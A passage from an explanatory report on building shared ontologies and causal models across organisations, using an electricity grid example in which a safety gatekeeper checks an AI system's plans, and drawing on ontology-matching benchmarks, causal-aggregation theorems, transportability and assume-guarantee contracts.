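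Volunteers supply most of Wikidata's content, but donations to the Wikimedia organisations pay for its servers and software developers. Hogan praises Wikidata for updating its RDF data whenever somebody edits the site, so nobody has to remember to update a separate copy.

However, volunteers can add data faster than the infrastructure can handle it. Wikidata's query service runs on a database program called Blazegraph. According to a developer's comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, nobody maintains Blazegraph any more and Wikimedia has to replace it. To relieve the strain, Wikimedia split the query service in 2025, putting scholarly articles in one part and almost everything else in the other.

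Most queries still worked after the split, but those that needed both parts failed unless somebody rewrote them. This was a particular problem for Scholia, a volunteer project that uses Wikidata to build profiles of researchers and institutions. Scholia's pages often combine an article from one part with information about its author from the other. Its volunteers had to rewrite queries because another organisation's database had grown too large, even though Wikidata's facts and ontology had not changed.

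A gatekeeper would face the same risk. If the grid operator reorganised its data service, the plant owner would have to rewrite and retest its queries before anyone could trust the gatekeeper's decisions.

### Is a paid team enough?

All three surviving projects have paid staff who are clearly responsible for the shared parts, even when volunteers or outside experts contribute much of the content. They also have many users who would notice if the model deteriorated. But three successes aren't enough to show which of these features matter, since failed projects might have had them too.

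Cyc, one of the longest-running projects in AI, had the first without much of the second. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense by recording in formal logic facts and rules that people take for granted. US government agencies and commercial customers funded his company, Cycorp, which employed specialists for decades to add and correct statements. The logic was consistent, and the staff checked it with software. Few projects have met more of the conditions on the Gene Ontology list.

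Cyc survived, but it never became a common foundation for other organisations' systems. Most of its knowledge was proprietary, and outsiders found the system hard to learn. Cycorp released a free version, OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017. A paid team can therefore maintain a formal model for a very long time without making it a shared one. The abandoned endpoints failed differently, because their publishers wanted to share data but no longer had enough reason to pay for it.

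Even a large and stable institution may not keep a shared data service going. The British Museum has existed since 1753 and employs people to catalogue its collection, but this did not protect its endpoint, an extra service that its own staff could do without.

The most useful condition may therefore be that contributors depend on the shared version. The grid operator's part would probably meet this condition, because Europe's operators already exchange grid models to plan their own work. An error about Line 7 would cause problems for the engineers who could correct it. The plant's maintenance schedule would probably be reliable for the same reason, if the owner also used it to book repair crews.

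The hospital is the weak point again. A levy on electricity companies, similar to SNOMED CT's membership fees, could pay for a small central team to host the model and review changes. But the team would still depend on the hospital to report its diesel level, and a separate entry that only the gatekeeper read could be wrong for months without inconveniencing anyone at the hospital. Taking the figure directly from the hospital's fuel-ordering system would be better, because the hospital's engineers would have a reason to fix that system when it was wrong.

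## Can organisations agree on what their terms mean?

An accurate, up-to-date entry can still mislead a gatekeeper if the organisation that wrote it uses terms differently from the one reading it. Organisations can often settle such a difference once somebody notices it, but noticing it is harder. The software that proposes mappings between terms makes enough mistakes that a check relying on ten mappings has a good chance of including a wrong one.

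### A plan for 90 megawatts

Suppose repairs will limit Line 7 to 10 megawatts for one day. The town needs 100 megawatts at noon, so the AI system proposes running the gas plant at 90. Before approving this, the gatekeeper looks up the plant's "available capacity".

The operator uses that term for the plant's maximum output with all its equipment working, which is 100 megawatts. The plant owner subtracts any capacity lost to maintenance. A cooling pump is under repair that day, so the owner's figure is 80 megawatts. Whoever set up the shared model saw two properties with the same name, both in megawatts, and declared them equivalent. The gatekeeper therefore accepts the operator's figure of 100 and approves the plan.

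Running the plant at 90 megawatts would overload it. If the plant's own controls held it at 80, Line 7 would have to carry the other 20, twice its limit for the day, and would disconnect.

Comparing the two organisations' past records might not reveal the mistake. For most of the year nothing is under repair, and both report 100 megawatts. Their figures differ only during maintenance, when the gatekeeper most needs the correct one.

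### Kinds of mismatch

*An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches* (Visser, Jones and colleagues, 1997) compared two ontologies of student records, which universities in Liverpool and Cardiff had developed independently for the same purpose. Cardiff's ontology had one term for students who had passed the year. Liverpool's also had a term for students "deemed" to have passed, for example because illness had kept them from meeting a formal requirement. Software can translate Liverpool's records into Cardiff's terms by merging the two groups, although this loses information. It can't do the reverse, because Cardiff's records don't show which group a student belongs to. Similarly, nobody can work out the owner's 80 megawatts from the operator's 100 without a list of current repairs.

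*Combining and Relating Ontologies* (Klein, 2001) merged this classification with several others. The middle column of the table gives examples from the two papers.

| Mismatch | Example from the research | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, different meanings | "Conductor" in music and in electrical engineering | "Available capacity" |
| Different words, same meaning | "Car" and "automobile" | "Line" and "AC Line" |
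| Different boundaries | Administrations that count different people as employees | A hospital "site" with or without the clinic across the road |
| Different levels of detail | "Passed", with or without a separate "deemed" | The plant as one unit, or as separate turbines |
| Different categories | Animals as mammals and birds, or as carnivores and herbivores | Customers grouped by voltage, or by how long they can go without power |
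| Different modelling choices | Time as a series of points, or as intervals | A repair as two events, or as one period |
| Different units or time frames | Miles and kilometres | Average demand over an hour, or the peak within it |

Klein considers differences in units very easy to solve, which is true of miles and kilometres. Differences in time frames can be harder to solve. An hourly average of 75 megawatts on Line 7 could include a peak of 85, which would disconnect the line, and the peak cannot be calculated from the average.

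Visser and colleagues tentatively ranked the mismatches by difficulty. They rated differences in categories as hard to reconcile and very likely to occur. They considered a word with two meanings manageable, because renaming one of the terms fixes it. Klein thought such words were much harder to handle, because software can't resolve the ambiguity without human knowledge. Both seem right about "available capacity". Renaming a term is quick, but first an engineer has to realise that the operator and the owner mean different things. The power industry's Common Information Model already avoids this ambiguity by giving a generating unit separate entries for its rated maximum and its current operating maximum.

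Two organisations can use the same formal definition of a term and still mean different things by it. Visser and colleagues describe two ontologies with identical rules connecting animals, birds and cormorants, but in one of them "cormorant" means a liver bird, one of a pair of bronze sculptures in Liverpool. This means "bird" and "animal" also cover different things, even though their definitions match word for word. Visser and colleagues conclude that whether two terms mean the same ultimately depends on the plain-language descriptions behind them. For the grid, the owner's engineers would have to write down what they mean by "available capacity", and someone at the operator would have to read that description.

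Some mismatches exist because organisations do different jobs. In slides on ontology mismatches, Smart and Engelbrecht compare British and US military planning. British Army plans state a mission's objectives and the reasons for them, while US Army plans give detailed instructions and little or no rationale. The two armies' planning ontologies differ in the same way, and no mapping between them can supply reasons that nobody recorded. The operator and the plant owner also have good reasons for their definitions. An engineer planning the grid ten years ahead wants a stable figure, while a trader selling tomorrow's electricity wants to know about the pump, so forcing both to use one definition would make the work harder for at least one of them.

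### How well does matching software work?

People usually start a mapping between two ontologies with software that compares the names, synonyms and positions of their terms and proposes matches. Experts then review some or all of the proposed matches.

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has tested such software since 2004. Organisers give each system two ontologies and compare the mappings it proposes with a reference set, which experts have usually made or checked. *Precision* is the share of the proposed mappings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct mappings that the system finds. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems, and the table shows some of the scores it reports.

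| Subject | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | Matcha | 95% | 93% |
| Human and mouse anatomy | Matching identical names only | 99.7% | 62% |
| Organising academic conferences | ALIN | 62% | 68% |
| Organising academic conferences | LogMap | 76% | 56% |
| Organising academic conferences | Matching identical names only | 76% | 41% |

Matcha's anatomy result is impressive, given that the task was to match about 3,300 human terms with about 2,700 mouse terms. Still, about 73 of its 1,485 mappings were wrong, and it missed about 105 correct ones.

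The conference ontologies are a better guide to the grid than the anatomy ones. Anatomists have had centuries to settle their vocabulary, so two body parts with the same name are almost always the same part. In the conference ontologies, about a quarter of the pairs with identical names were not matches according to the reference. Whoever equated the two "available capacities" because they had the same name made this mistake.

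These tests also mostly require systems to judge whether two terms are equivalent, as "car" and "automobile" are. The correct mapping for the plant is instead a formula, in which the owner's figure equals the operator's minus whatever is under repair. OAEI has a separate track for mappings that involve more than two terms. For example, one conference ontology has a term for an accepted paper, while another can express this only as a paper whose decision is an acceptance. Matcha was the only system to enter this part of the conference test in 2025, and organisers who checked its complex mappings by hand found none correct.

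Exact equivalents may not exist for most terms. A new OAEI track in 2025 used product classification standards that companies rely on for purchasing. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues list 329 exact equivalents between two of these standards, eClass and UNSPSC, and 55,573 pairs of categories that merely overlap. Another pair, ETIM and eClass, had 2,371 equivalents and 291 overlaps, so the problem varies a great deal between pairs of standards.

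Near-matches are more dangerous than obvious errors because a tired reviewer could easily approve them. *The Science Data Lake* (2026), a project that combines records of 293 million research papers, used software to match terms with 13 scientific ontologies and scored each match for similarity from 0 to 1. In a hand-labelled sample, all 50 matches that scored at least 0.95 were correct, but only 51 of the 100 that scored between 0.85 and 0.95 were. The other 49 linked terms that were related but not equivalent, like the two capacities.

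### How much can reviewers fix?

Expert reviewers can improve the software's results if they make few mistakes. OAEI tests this with simulated reviewers who give wrong answers at a chosen rate. On the conference ontologies, ALIN scored 0.67 on a combined measure of precision and recall without a reviewer. With 187 requests to a reviewer who made no mistakes, it scored 0.79. The score fell to 0.71 when the reviewer was wrong 10% of the time and to 0.64 at 20%, which was worse than having no reviewer.

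Most of the mappings that ALIN sent to the reviewer were wrong, so even a small error rate produced many false approvals. At a 10% error rate, only 56% of the reviewer's approvals were correct. LogMap sent the reviewer fewer questions, and its results improved less with a perfect reviewer but also suffered less from a reviewer's errors.

Expert time is scarce too. When OAEI tested software on large anatomy ontologies in 2006, four systems produced more than 8,000 mappings. OAEI's *Results for the Anatomy Task* explains that creating a reference set was not feasible because of the ontologies' size and the expertise required. The anatomy test in the table uses smaller ontologies, for which experts eventually compiled a reference set.

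It takes less work to run several programs and keep the mappings on which they agree. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) tried this on a collection that now forms part of OAEI's tests. The programs produced very different sets of mappings, and the paper warns that a wrong mapping enters the consensus if just two programs agree on it. Several programs could easily agree on "available capacity", since they would all be given the same name and unit. Language models can now do some of the reviewing as well, according to *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026).

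### Using logic to find mistakes

A reasoning program can catch some wrong mappings because they lead to contradictions. Suppose the operator's ontology states that nothing is both a load and a generating unit, and the hospital's ontology classes its emergency supply as hospital equipment. If one person maps "hospital equipment" to "load" and another maps "emergency supply" to "generating unit", any emergency supply would be both a load and a generating unit, which breaks the operator's rule.

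This happens on a large scale in medicine. In *Logic-based Assessment of the Compatibility of UMLS Ontology Sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues (2011) merged large medical ontologies using mappings from a US National Library of Medicine collection. When they combined SNOMED CT with the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, more than 20,000 concepts became impossible, meaning that nothing could belong to them without a contradiction. There may have been fewer wrong mappings than that, because one mistake near the top of a hierarchy can affect everything below it.

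LogMap looks for such contradictions and removes mappings that cause them. In OAEI's 2025 anatomy test, only four of the 11 systems produced mappings free of contradictions, and all four were versions of LogMap. The most accurate system, Matcha, was not among them. In the conference test, LogMap's mappings again had no contradictions but about a quarter of them were wrong, so passing a logical check is weak evidence that a mapping is right.

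The check also depends on how many rules the ontologies contain. If the shared model included a rule that a plant has exactly one available capacity at any moment, the operator's 100 and the owner's 80 would contradict each other once both were in the graph. Without that rule, a program would store both values without reporting a contradiction.

Rules can also be wrong. Hogan gives the example of an ontology with the rule that all mayors are people, although Sunol, California, once elected a dog called Bosco as mayor. A gatekeeper that treated every contradiction as a dangerous mapping would also stop when the rule itself was wrong.

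Even people editing a single ontology can confuse its categories. Wikidata has one relation for members of a class and another for subclasses, and its editors often mix them up. *Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata* (Brasileiro et al., 2016) found statements that together implied that Tim Berners-Lee was a profession. He is a computer scientist, and editors had entered "computer scientist" as both a member and a subclass of "profession".

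### When one wrong link joins everything

OWL has a "same as" link for stating that two identifiers refer to one thing. This is a strong claim, because everything true of one must then be true of the other. For example, a mapping agency might use "Substation B" for a building from 1962, while the operator uses it for the electrical equipment inside, which it replaced in 2015. If someone links the two, a program will infer that the equipment dates from 1962.

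Publishers often use the link more loosely than this. Halpin and colleagues (2010), in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same*, judged about a fifth of a small sample of links to be wrong. Other samples have had error rates as low as 3%, but even a low rate can produce many false matches, because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

Beek, Raad and colleagues (2018) followed these chains through about 559 million links for *sameAs.cc*, a dataset of identity links from across the web. They found about 49 million groups of identifiers, each group supposedly referring to a single thing. The largest group had nearly 178,000 members, including Albert Einstein, many countries and a blank piece of text. Most groups were small and many were probably correct, but a program that accepted every link would treat Einstein and those countries as the same thing.

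Errors in ordinary mappings also accumulate, though less dramatically. As with statements that go out of date, ten independent mappings that are each 95% likely to be right have only about a 60% chance of all being right. A check using ten mappings as precise as Matcha's for anatomy would have roughly the same chance. With LogMap's 76% precision on the conference ontologies, the chance falls to about 6%. For a 99% chance that all ten are right, each would need to be about 99.9% reliable. Real errors often occur together, since one misunderstanding about maintenance could affect several mappings at once. With the same precision, this clustering would raise the chance that all ten are right but also make a failure harder to contain.

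Many wrong mappings might be harmless because they would not change the gatekeeper's decision, but nobody can identify those without knowing which mappings are wrong.

A correct mapping can become wrong later. Polleres and colleagues point out that a link always refers to a particular version of another dataset, and that publishers may not keep old versions. If the owner decided next year to subtract planned as well as current repairs, the mapping would look the same but produce different numbers.

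### A common foundation for everyone

Organisations can reduce mismatches by building on the same *top-level ontology*, which defines very general categories such as objects, events and time. Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard, separates things that persist, such as a power plant, from things that happen, such as a repair. Others treat everything as extended in time, so a plant has stages just as it has parts. In these ontologies, "the plant during the pump repair" would be a thing in its own right, with a capacity of 80 megawatts.

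This lets the operator and the owner express the difference between their figures neatly, but they still have to notice the difference and work out which figure a column in an old database contains. Noy (2004), in *Semantic Integration*, similarly argues that organisations will need mappings between their ontologies even if these extend the same top-level ontology.

The Treasury launched the UK's National Digital Twin programme in 2018 so that the owners of digital twins of the country's infrastructure could connect them and plan together. A *digital twin* is a computer model of a physical thing, such as a bridge or a water network, that is kept up to date with data from the real thing. The Centre for Digital Built Britain, at the University of Cambridge, designed a common framework with a top-level Foundation Data Model, a library of shared definitions and software for exchanging data. Its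 experts surveyed existing top-level ontologies in 2020, then chose an approach that treats objects as extended in time.

The centre closed in September 2022, when its planned funding ended, with the Foundation Data Model unfinished. The programme moved into government, which turned to the Information Exchange Standard, an existing government ontology that treats time in much the same way.

Meanwhile, the centre had helped Anglian Water, BT and UK Power Networks build the Climate Resilience Demonstrator, in which the companies combined data about their equipment to study how a flood that disabled one network would affect the other two. The three companies were in much the same position as the operator, the plant owner and the hospital, and they built the demonstrator without a finished national model.

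The programme's time at Cambridge ended before many companies could try the common model, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have adopted it. But the demonstrator suggests that organisations agree sooner when only a few are involved and they share a definite question. Maedche and colleagues (2002) made a similar point in *MAFRA*, that a single department can usually agree on an ontology but a whole company finds it very difficult. Small vocabularies are also easier to agree on. Hogan cites a survey of 1,014 linked datasets in which 69% used FOAF, a short vocabulary for describing people, and 56% used Dublin Core, which describes documents.

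### Hubs and separate contexts

Organisations that keep their own ontologies can map them to each other directly or through a hub. For 20 organisations, a hub requires 20 mappings instead of 190, but each translation then goes through two mappings. If each mapping is right 95% of the time, the translation is right about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for a direct mapping.

A hub is still the better choice for a gatekeeper, because experts could spend more than nine times as long on each pair for the same total effort. But the hub must be detailed enough. If it had only one entry for capacity, the operator and the owner would both map their figures to it, and they would repeat the original mistake, this time with an official definition to support it.

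The organisations could also keep their statements separate. The gatekeeper would store the operator's claims and the owner's claims in different contexts, each of which has to be consistent only with itself. Cyc, the long-running common-sense project, divided its knowledge into thousands of such contexts. If the AI system proposed running the plant at 90 megawatts, the gatekeeper would ask both organisations for the available capacity, get answers of 100 and 80 megawatts, and refuse the plan or send it to an engineer.

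The main advantage of separate contexts is that they make disagreements visible. The gatekeeper still needs some mappings to establish that both answers concern the same plant and roughly the same quantity, and a rule for choosing between them. The cautious choice is the lower figure for a plant's capacity but the higher one for the town's demand, so a person would have to set the rule for each quantity. With 20 organisations and no agreed terms, the gatekeeper might find so many conflicts that it rarely approved anything.

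For the grid, a small hub combined with separate contexts looks most practical. The three organisations could agree on careful definitions of the few dozen quantities the safety specification uses, and keep their own terms for everything else. They should test each definition on an unusual day as well as a normal one. To test the definition of available capacity, they would ask both the operator and the owner for the figure on a day when the pump was out of service.

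## Can causal models from different organisations be combined?

Even if the operator, the plant owner and the hospital agree on what every term means, they may disagree about what causes what, and no rule for combining their views can always be both even-handed and coherent. They can merge their causal models where one organisation's account is a more detailed version of another's. Elsewhere, they may do better to keep their models separate, with each organisation publishing only what it assumes about its neighbours and what it promises them.

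### Three accounts of one blackout

A *structural causal model* is the standard mathematical form of a causal model. It has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and an equation for each of the other variables. In the grid model, the town's demand could be a background variable, and the equation for the flow on Line 7 would be "flow = demand - plant's output". To predict what happens if someone shuts the plant down, a program replaces the equation for the plant's output with "output = 0" and keeps the other equations. A *causal graph* shows the same model as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables whose equations use it. Most methods require a graph without cycles, so that a program can start from the background variables and calculate the others in order.

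Now suppose the region had a blackout last winter. Within a few seconds, the gas plant stopped, Line 7 disconnected and the voltage at Substation B collapsed. The operator thinks the plant stopped first, which overloaded the line, and that losing the line made the voltage collapse. The owner thinks the line disconnected first, which made the voltage collapse, and that the collapse triggered protective equipment that stopped the plant. The hospital thinks the voltage collapsed first, which stopped the plant, and that losing the plant overloaded the line. The organisations decide to vote on each arrow.

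| Arrow | Operator | Plant owner | Hospital | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant stops → line disconnects | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Line disconnects → voltage collapses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voltage collapses → plant stops | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each organisation's account makes sense, but the majority's account is circular. A program can't use it to predict whether a cold evening would cause another blackout, because the equations hold both when all three events happen and when none does.

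Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, describe the same pattern for an aid agency that asks three experts about crop yields, famine and political conflict. They also prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule for combining causal graphs can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The rule accepts any combination of views, as long as nobody's own graph contains a cycle.
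2. The combined graph never contains a cycle.
3. The decision on each arrow depends only on people's views about that arrow, and the rule doesn't favour "yes" over "no" or the reverse.
4. No single person always gets their way.

The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's result that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

### What each way out costs

The theorem would not apply if the organisations agreed on the order of events and accepted that causes come before effects. No arrow could then point backwards in time, so no vote could produce a cycle. This looks promising for the grid, because protective equipment usually records when it acted, but the next blackout might unfold in a different order. A model that covered both blackouts would need separate variables for each moment, such as the voltage in one second and the plant's output in the next, which would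 make it much larger.

Another option is to require more than a simple majority. Bradley and colleagues show that cycles are impossible only if the number of votes needed for an arrow is greater than

n × (m − 1) / m

where n is the number of voters and m is the number of variables. With 20 organisations and 10 variables, an arrow would need 19 votes. Once there are at least as many variables as organisations, every arrow needs unanimous support, and any useful model of the grid would have far more variables than contributors.

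Requiring unanimity would remove all three arrows from the blackout example. The combined model would then predict that stopping the plant has no effect on Line 7, although two of the three organisations believe it does. This is a bad way for a gatekeeper to fail, because it would treat disagreement about a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

The organisations could also vote on one arrow at a time and reject any arrow that would complete a cycle. The result would depend on the order of the votes, and Bradley and colleagues warn that whoever sets the agenda could exploit this. The plant owner would want the vote on "plant stops → line disconnects" to come last, because the rule would then reject that arrow and the gatekeeper would have less reason to block a shutdown.

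Another rule picks the graph that differs from the organisations' own graphs on the fewest arrows. In this example, the three original graphs tie. Finally, the organisations could let one trusted expert decide on the arrows. The operator is the obvious choice for Line 7, but it knows little about the hospital's wiring.

Asking narrower questions may help. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) contrasts merging experts' complete graphs with pooling their answers about individual pairs of variables. Merging works poorly when experts contradict each other, and pooling makes better use of people who each know only a fragment. With pooling, the hospital could answer questions about its generator without taking a position on the voltage at Substation B.

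### Averaging the probabilities instead

Organisations that average their probabilities to avoid arguing about causal arrows can create a connection that none of them believes in. Suppose the operator thinks Line 7 and the hospital's generator each have a 10% chance of failing in a storm, while the hospital puts both figures at 30%. Both consider the two failures independent, so the operator's chance of a double failure is 1% and the hospital's is 9%.

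The average of 1% and 9% is 5%. But each failure has an average chance of 20%, and two independent failures with that chance would coincide only 4% of the time. The averaged figures therefore imply that the failures tend to occur together.

Bradley and colleagues recommend agreeing on the graph first and then combining the probabilities for each variable separately, which gives 4% here. This method lets the operator's opinion count for more on the line and the hospital's for more on the generator. It also requires simpler judgments. In their famine example, each expert supplies nine probabilities, such as the chance of a good crop when rainfall is low, instead of 15 for combinations of all four variables.

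For a gatekeeper, though, 5% may be the better figure. If one organisation is right about both failures but nobody knows which organisation that is, the chance of a double failure is either 1% or 9%. If those two figures are equally likely to be correct, the overall chance is 5%. The failures appear connected because it is uncertain which organisation is right.

### Merging only what is compatible

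*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020, extended from a 2018 conference paper) describes a way to merge causal models without voting. Two models can be merged only if, for each variable they share, one model's account is consistent with the other's and at least as detailed. The merged model uses the more detailed account.

For example, in the operator's model, the hospital's wards have power whenever Substation B does. The hospital's model also includes a switch between the substation and the wards, and a generator that can supply the wards if there is diesel. The table shows how well the two models meet the strictest conditions.

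| Condition | What it requires | Do the two models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | Both models allow the same values for the shared variable | Yes, if both use only "on" and "off" |
| Same nearest causes | Tracing back from the wards in the detailed model leads first to the direct causes in the simpler one, ignoring variables the simpler model lacks | Yes, because Substation B lies just behind the switch |
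| No way around | Every outside influence on the wards acts through the causes in the simpler model | No, because diesel can supply the wards without Substation B |
| Same predictions | If the other shared variables have the same values, both models give the same result | No, because the wards may still have power when Substation B is off |

A weaker version of the test can allow this merger. It replaces the last two conditions and requires only that the models agree when the background variables found in just one of them are set to a chosen default value. If the default is an empty diesel tank, the two models agree, because the wards then depend entirely on Substation B. The merged model uses the hospital's equation, and the operator's predictions remain correct when the tank is empty.

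For every shared variable, somebody would have to decide which organisation's account was more detailed and work out what the other organisation had assumed. This would be slow, but it would reveal the operator's unstated assumption that there was no generator.

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that a merged model has no cycles and preserves the conclusions of the original models, given the default values. The merged model also lets analysts answer questions that they couldn't answer with either original alone, such as what would happen to the wards if the plant closed at noon while the tank was empty.

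However, an ordinary disagreement is enough to prevent a merger. In one version of the famine example, one expert thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, and another thinks it causes famine directly. Neither account is a more detailed version of the other, so the models can't be merged as they stand. Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that real models often fail the strict test.

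They also built two models from published research on radicalisation in prisons, one for a prison in Pennsylvania and one for the Texas system. Disorder contributes to radicalisation in the same way in both models, but the causes of disorder differ. A still weaker test allowed a partial merger, which leaves some questions unanswered because neither source described what happens when both sets of causes change. A gatekeeper could treat a missing answer as a reason to refuse an action or ask an engineer, which is safer than relying on an arrow chosen by vote.

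The organisations can also isolate a disputed part and merge the rest. For the disputed part, Alrajeh and colleagues would give each possible model a probability based on how reliable its author is. This brings back the problem of choosing weights, which could decide whether the gatekeeper approved a night-time shutdown. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the approach to experts who disagree because they focus on different parts of a problem.

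Even checking compatibility can be hard. The check is easy if each equation is written out as a complete table of inputs and results, but a table for 30 on/off inputs has more than a billion rows. If the equations are written in a shorter form, no known method is fast in every case. Many of the grid's equations have only a few inputs, so the check might still be manageable.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a merged model is right. Alrajeh and colleagues assume that two experts who use the same variable mean the same thing by it, so the merged model could be wrong if the experts unknowingly define "available capacity" differently. There may also be more than one way to combine compatible models. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) notes earlier findings that several partial causal views need not determine a single joint model.

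### Using a result from another region

An organisation may also want to reuse a result that somebody measured elsewhere. Suppose another region has tested a fast way to restart a gas plant. The restart overloaded a line in 1% of cases when the load on the grid was low and in 10% of cases when it was high. The load there is high 10% of the time, so the overall risk was

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

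In the plant owner's region, the load is high half the time. If the risk at each level of load is the same as in the other region, the overall risk is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

A gatekeeper with a 3% limit should therefore allow the restart in the first region and block it in the second. Copying the 1.9% figure into a shared model would lead to the wrong decision, even though the measurement was accurate.

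*Transportability* is the question of when a causal result from one setting can be used in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, discuss a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York City, where people are older on average. Their formula for this case is the one used above. For the grid, it is

P\*(overload | do(restart)) = Σ P(overload | do(restart), load) × P\*(load)

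The asterisk marks probabilities in the new region, and Σ means adding up the results for low and high load. The first term on the right comes from the original tests. The second comes from ordinary records in the new region, so nobody has to repeat a dangerous experiment there.

The formula gives the wrong answer if a restart at the same load is riskier in one region than in the other, for example because one has older protective switches. It also can't fill in a missing measurement. If the first region had tested the restart only at low load, there would be no figure for high load.

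A subtler mistake is to reweight by something that is only correlated with the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles trial recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, the difference in skills doesn't matter, and reweighting by it would introduce an error. On the grid, the first region might have recorded cold days instead of load, because its homes use electric heating and load rises when it's cold. If the owner's region is cold half the time but heats its homes with gas, its load might be high only 10% of the time. Reweighting by cold days would then give a risk of 5.5% instead of the true 1.9%.

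The formula also fails if the action changes the variable used for reweighting. Suppose restarting the plant draws so much power that the load is high in 80% of restarts, although it is normally high only half the time. The risk would then be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. The correct weights are the probabilities of each load level after a restart, which ordinary records may not include.

We can't tell from statistics alone which of these situations applies, because different causal explanations can produce identical data. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore use a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks each variable that might work differently in the two settings. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining from any such diagram whether a result can be transferred.

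Somebody still has to put the marks in the right places. Leaving one out means claiming that the two regions are the same in that respect, and an engineer who knows only one region can't justify that claim. A shared model would need to store the conditions of each test along with its result, including details that may have seemed irrelevant at the time, such as the age of the switches.

### Learning one model from separate data

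The organisations could instead learn one causal model from all their data. *Federated causal discovery* does this without collecting the raw data in one place. Each organisation calculates statistics from its own records, and a server combines the statistics.

*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (Hahn, Zajak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fitting one statistical model across two sites' records detects a real connection that combining their separate test results misses. Each site tested whether two variables were related after allowing for a third. Combining the results of these tests gave a p-value of 0.13, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while the single model gave 0.03. The method also works when sites record different variables and when some common causes are hidden. If the evidence fits several graphs, the method returns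 all of them, and a gatekeeper could check an action against each one.

That example used simulated data, but researchers have tried related methods on real organisations' records, mostly in medicine. *Federated causal discovery in medicine* describes a study of endometrial cancer at 19 clinics. Privacy rules and lengthy ethical approvals made it infeasible to pool the patients' records. The researchers developed a method that accounted for the clinics' different reasons for missing data, since ignoring those differences could have distorted the graph.

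Researchers have run larger tests of *federated causal inference*, which estimates the size of an effect once they have chosen a cause and outcome to study. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used one method to compare the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines across five regional sites of the US Veterans Affairs health system. Its standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, were 26% to 67% lower than those of traditional methods. Another method, applied to pancreatic cancer data from three countries, gave practically the same result as pooling the records.

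These successes depend on the organisations having comparable data. *Federated causal inference based on real-world observational data sources* presents a framework for studying vaccines with health records from several regions. It starts from a common data model, so the regions have to agree on definitions first. The hospitals in such studies also record similar facts about different patients, whereas the operator, the plant owner and the hospital record different facts about the same grid. Guo and colleagues compare 34 methods for estimating causal effects and classify 33 as designed only for similar facts about different subjects. Causal discovery methods do exist for different facts about the same subjects, including some aimed at smart grids.

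Guo and colleagues also warn that causes may work differently at each site, so no single graph is right for every site, and that mistakes in the graph carry over into the estimated effects. For a gatekeeper, the lack of rare events in the data may be an even bigger problem. If Line 7 has never been overloaded while the plant was off, the combined records won't show what an overload would do.

### Publishing only the boundary

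Organisations can avoid much of this work by describing only the points where their systems meet. In an *assume-guarantee contract*, each organisation states what it needs from its neighbours and what it promises if it gets it. For a three-hour shutdown on Tuesday, the contracts might look like this:

| Organisation | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | Substation B can supply power to restart the plant | The plant will be off only from 3 to 6 a.m. |
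| Operator | The plant will be off only from 3 to 6 a.m., and the town will need at most 60 megawatts | Substation B will not lose power for more than 8 hours |
| Hospital | Substation B will not lose power for more than 12 hours | Critical wards will keep their power |

Software can check whether each guarantee is strong enough for the assumptions that rely on it. The operator's guarantee of 8 hours satisfies the hospital's assumption of 12, but a guarantee of 16 would not. The hospital doesn't have to publish its wiring or its exact diesel level, or agree with the operator about what caused last winter's blackout.

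Contracts make it easier to combine probabilities too. If each of the three guarantees has at most a 0.02% chance of failing when its assumptions hold, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.06%, whether or not the failures are related. That would meet a limit of 0.1%. With 20 such guarantees, the upper bound would rise to 0.4%, so each organisation in a large system would have to make much stronger guarantees.

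Companies that develop automated cars have agreed on part of such a contract. Every automated car has to assume something about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. In 2022, IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's working group page, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do in a range of driving scenarios. People from Intel, Waymo and Uber have held leading positions in the working group (IEEE, 2022). Competing companies could therefore agree on what their safety models should take into account without merging the models.

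Developers still need to choose numbers for these assumptions, and their choices can greatly change the gap a car needs to leave. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, and the one behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front can't brake harder than that, a gap of 15 metres is enough to avoid a collision. If it can brake at 8, the gap has to be about 34 metres. IEEE (2024) published a companion guide on choosing such values, updating them as a situation develops and checking them, but says that following the guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". IEEE also reports that it approved an amendment to the standard in 2025, so the list of assumptions needs maintaining too.

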